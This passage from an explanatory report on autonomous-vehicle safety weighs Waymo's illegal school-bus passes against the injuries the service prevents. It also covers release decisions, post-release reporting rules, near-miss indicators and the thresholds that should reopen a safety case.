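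The total-risk argument is nevertheless stronger than it may sound. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping the service during the hours the district named would move 20,000 miles a week to human drivers. With the injury-crash rates that Waymo publishes, 3.77 per million miles for people and 0.67 for its cars, this would cause

$$0.02 \times (3.77 - 0.67) = 0.062 \text{ extra injury crashes per week}$$

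At 1.5 illegal school bus passes a week, stopping Waymo's service would prevent more injuries than it caused only if each pass had at least a 4% chance of injuring someone. But drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally 10,000 to 12,000 times a year. At 4%, they would have injured at least 400 people a year, and the city would almost certainly have noticed. The service therefore probably prevented more injuries than these failures caused, unless Waymo's passes were far more dangerous than other drivers'.

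That is a reason to keep the service running, but it doesn't justify releasing the faulty software. In August 2025, the alternative to the new release was the previous one, in which this fault had not appeared, according to the recall report. If a test had exposed the fault then, an assessor should have blocked the release whatever the fleet's average, because keeping the previous version would have had few drawbacks and would not have put more human drivers on the road.

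Once the cars are in service, the choice is harder, but there are still options besides continuing or stopping. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a suitable correction and whether it planned a recall. The company could also have routed cars away from bus stops, returned to older software or had a second person confirm each remote answer about a school bus. These measures would have kept most of the benefit while Waymo established that its correction worked.

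### Monitoring after release

Crash reports alone would have missed the school-bus fault, because American rules did not require Waymo to report violations that involved no crash, such as the one its monitoring had found on September 22. By contrast, a mandatory crash report prompted NHTSA's investigation into the Santa Monica collision (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). NHTSA (2026) asked to renew its reporting requirements in a streamlined form that focuses on safety-critical information.

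The UN rules go further by requiring manufacturers to notify authorities quickly of critical occurrences, report other significant events soon afterwards and describe broader trends periodically. The draft guidance of May 2026 provides templates for these reports and sets thresholds for what counts as critical.

Consumer Reports wants each American report to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a system failed, whether the car tried to reach a safe stop and whether a remote operator was involved. It also wants operators to report miles driven. For the school-bus problem, a regulator would instead need to know how many stopped buses the cars met, how many they passed and which software version they were running each time.

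Operators can also report indicators that give earlier warning, such as near misses. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested such indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). Most alarms would still be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes, so a rise in the number of alarms is more informative than any single alarm.

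The safety case should state in advance which findings will reopen the decision, such as a failure rate higher than predicted. The braking car, at one step-out per 100 hours, is predicted to have 4.3 collisions in a million hours. If the assessor reopens the decision at nine collisions, there is only a 3% chance of reaching that limit when the prediction is right. But if the true rate is twice as high, the chance is still only about half. Because a limit on collisions can be slow to reveal that the prediction was too low, the assessor should also set limits on near misses.

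There should also be a review when the system is used in new places or weather, when it runs new software, or after even one severe failure of a kind that is not in the safety case.

If a failure recurs after its repair, the assessor can review the repair without waiting for statistics, because the recurrence already shows that the repair did not remove the failure. Under that rule, Waymo's school-bus correction would have been reviewed by December 2025, eleven months before NHTSA opened its query into the remedy.
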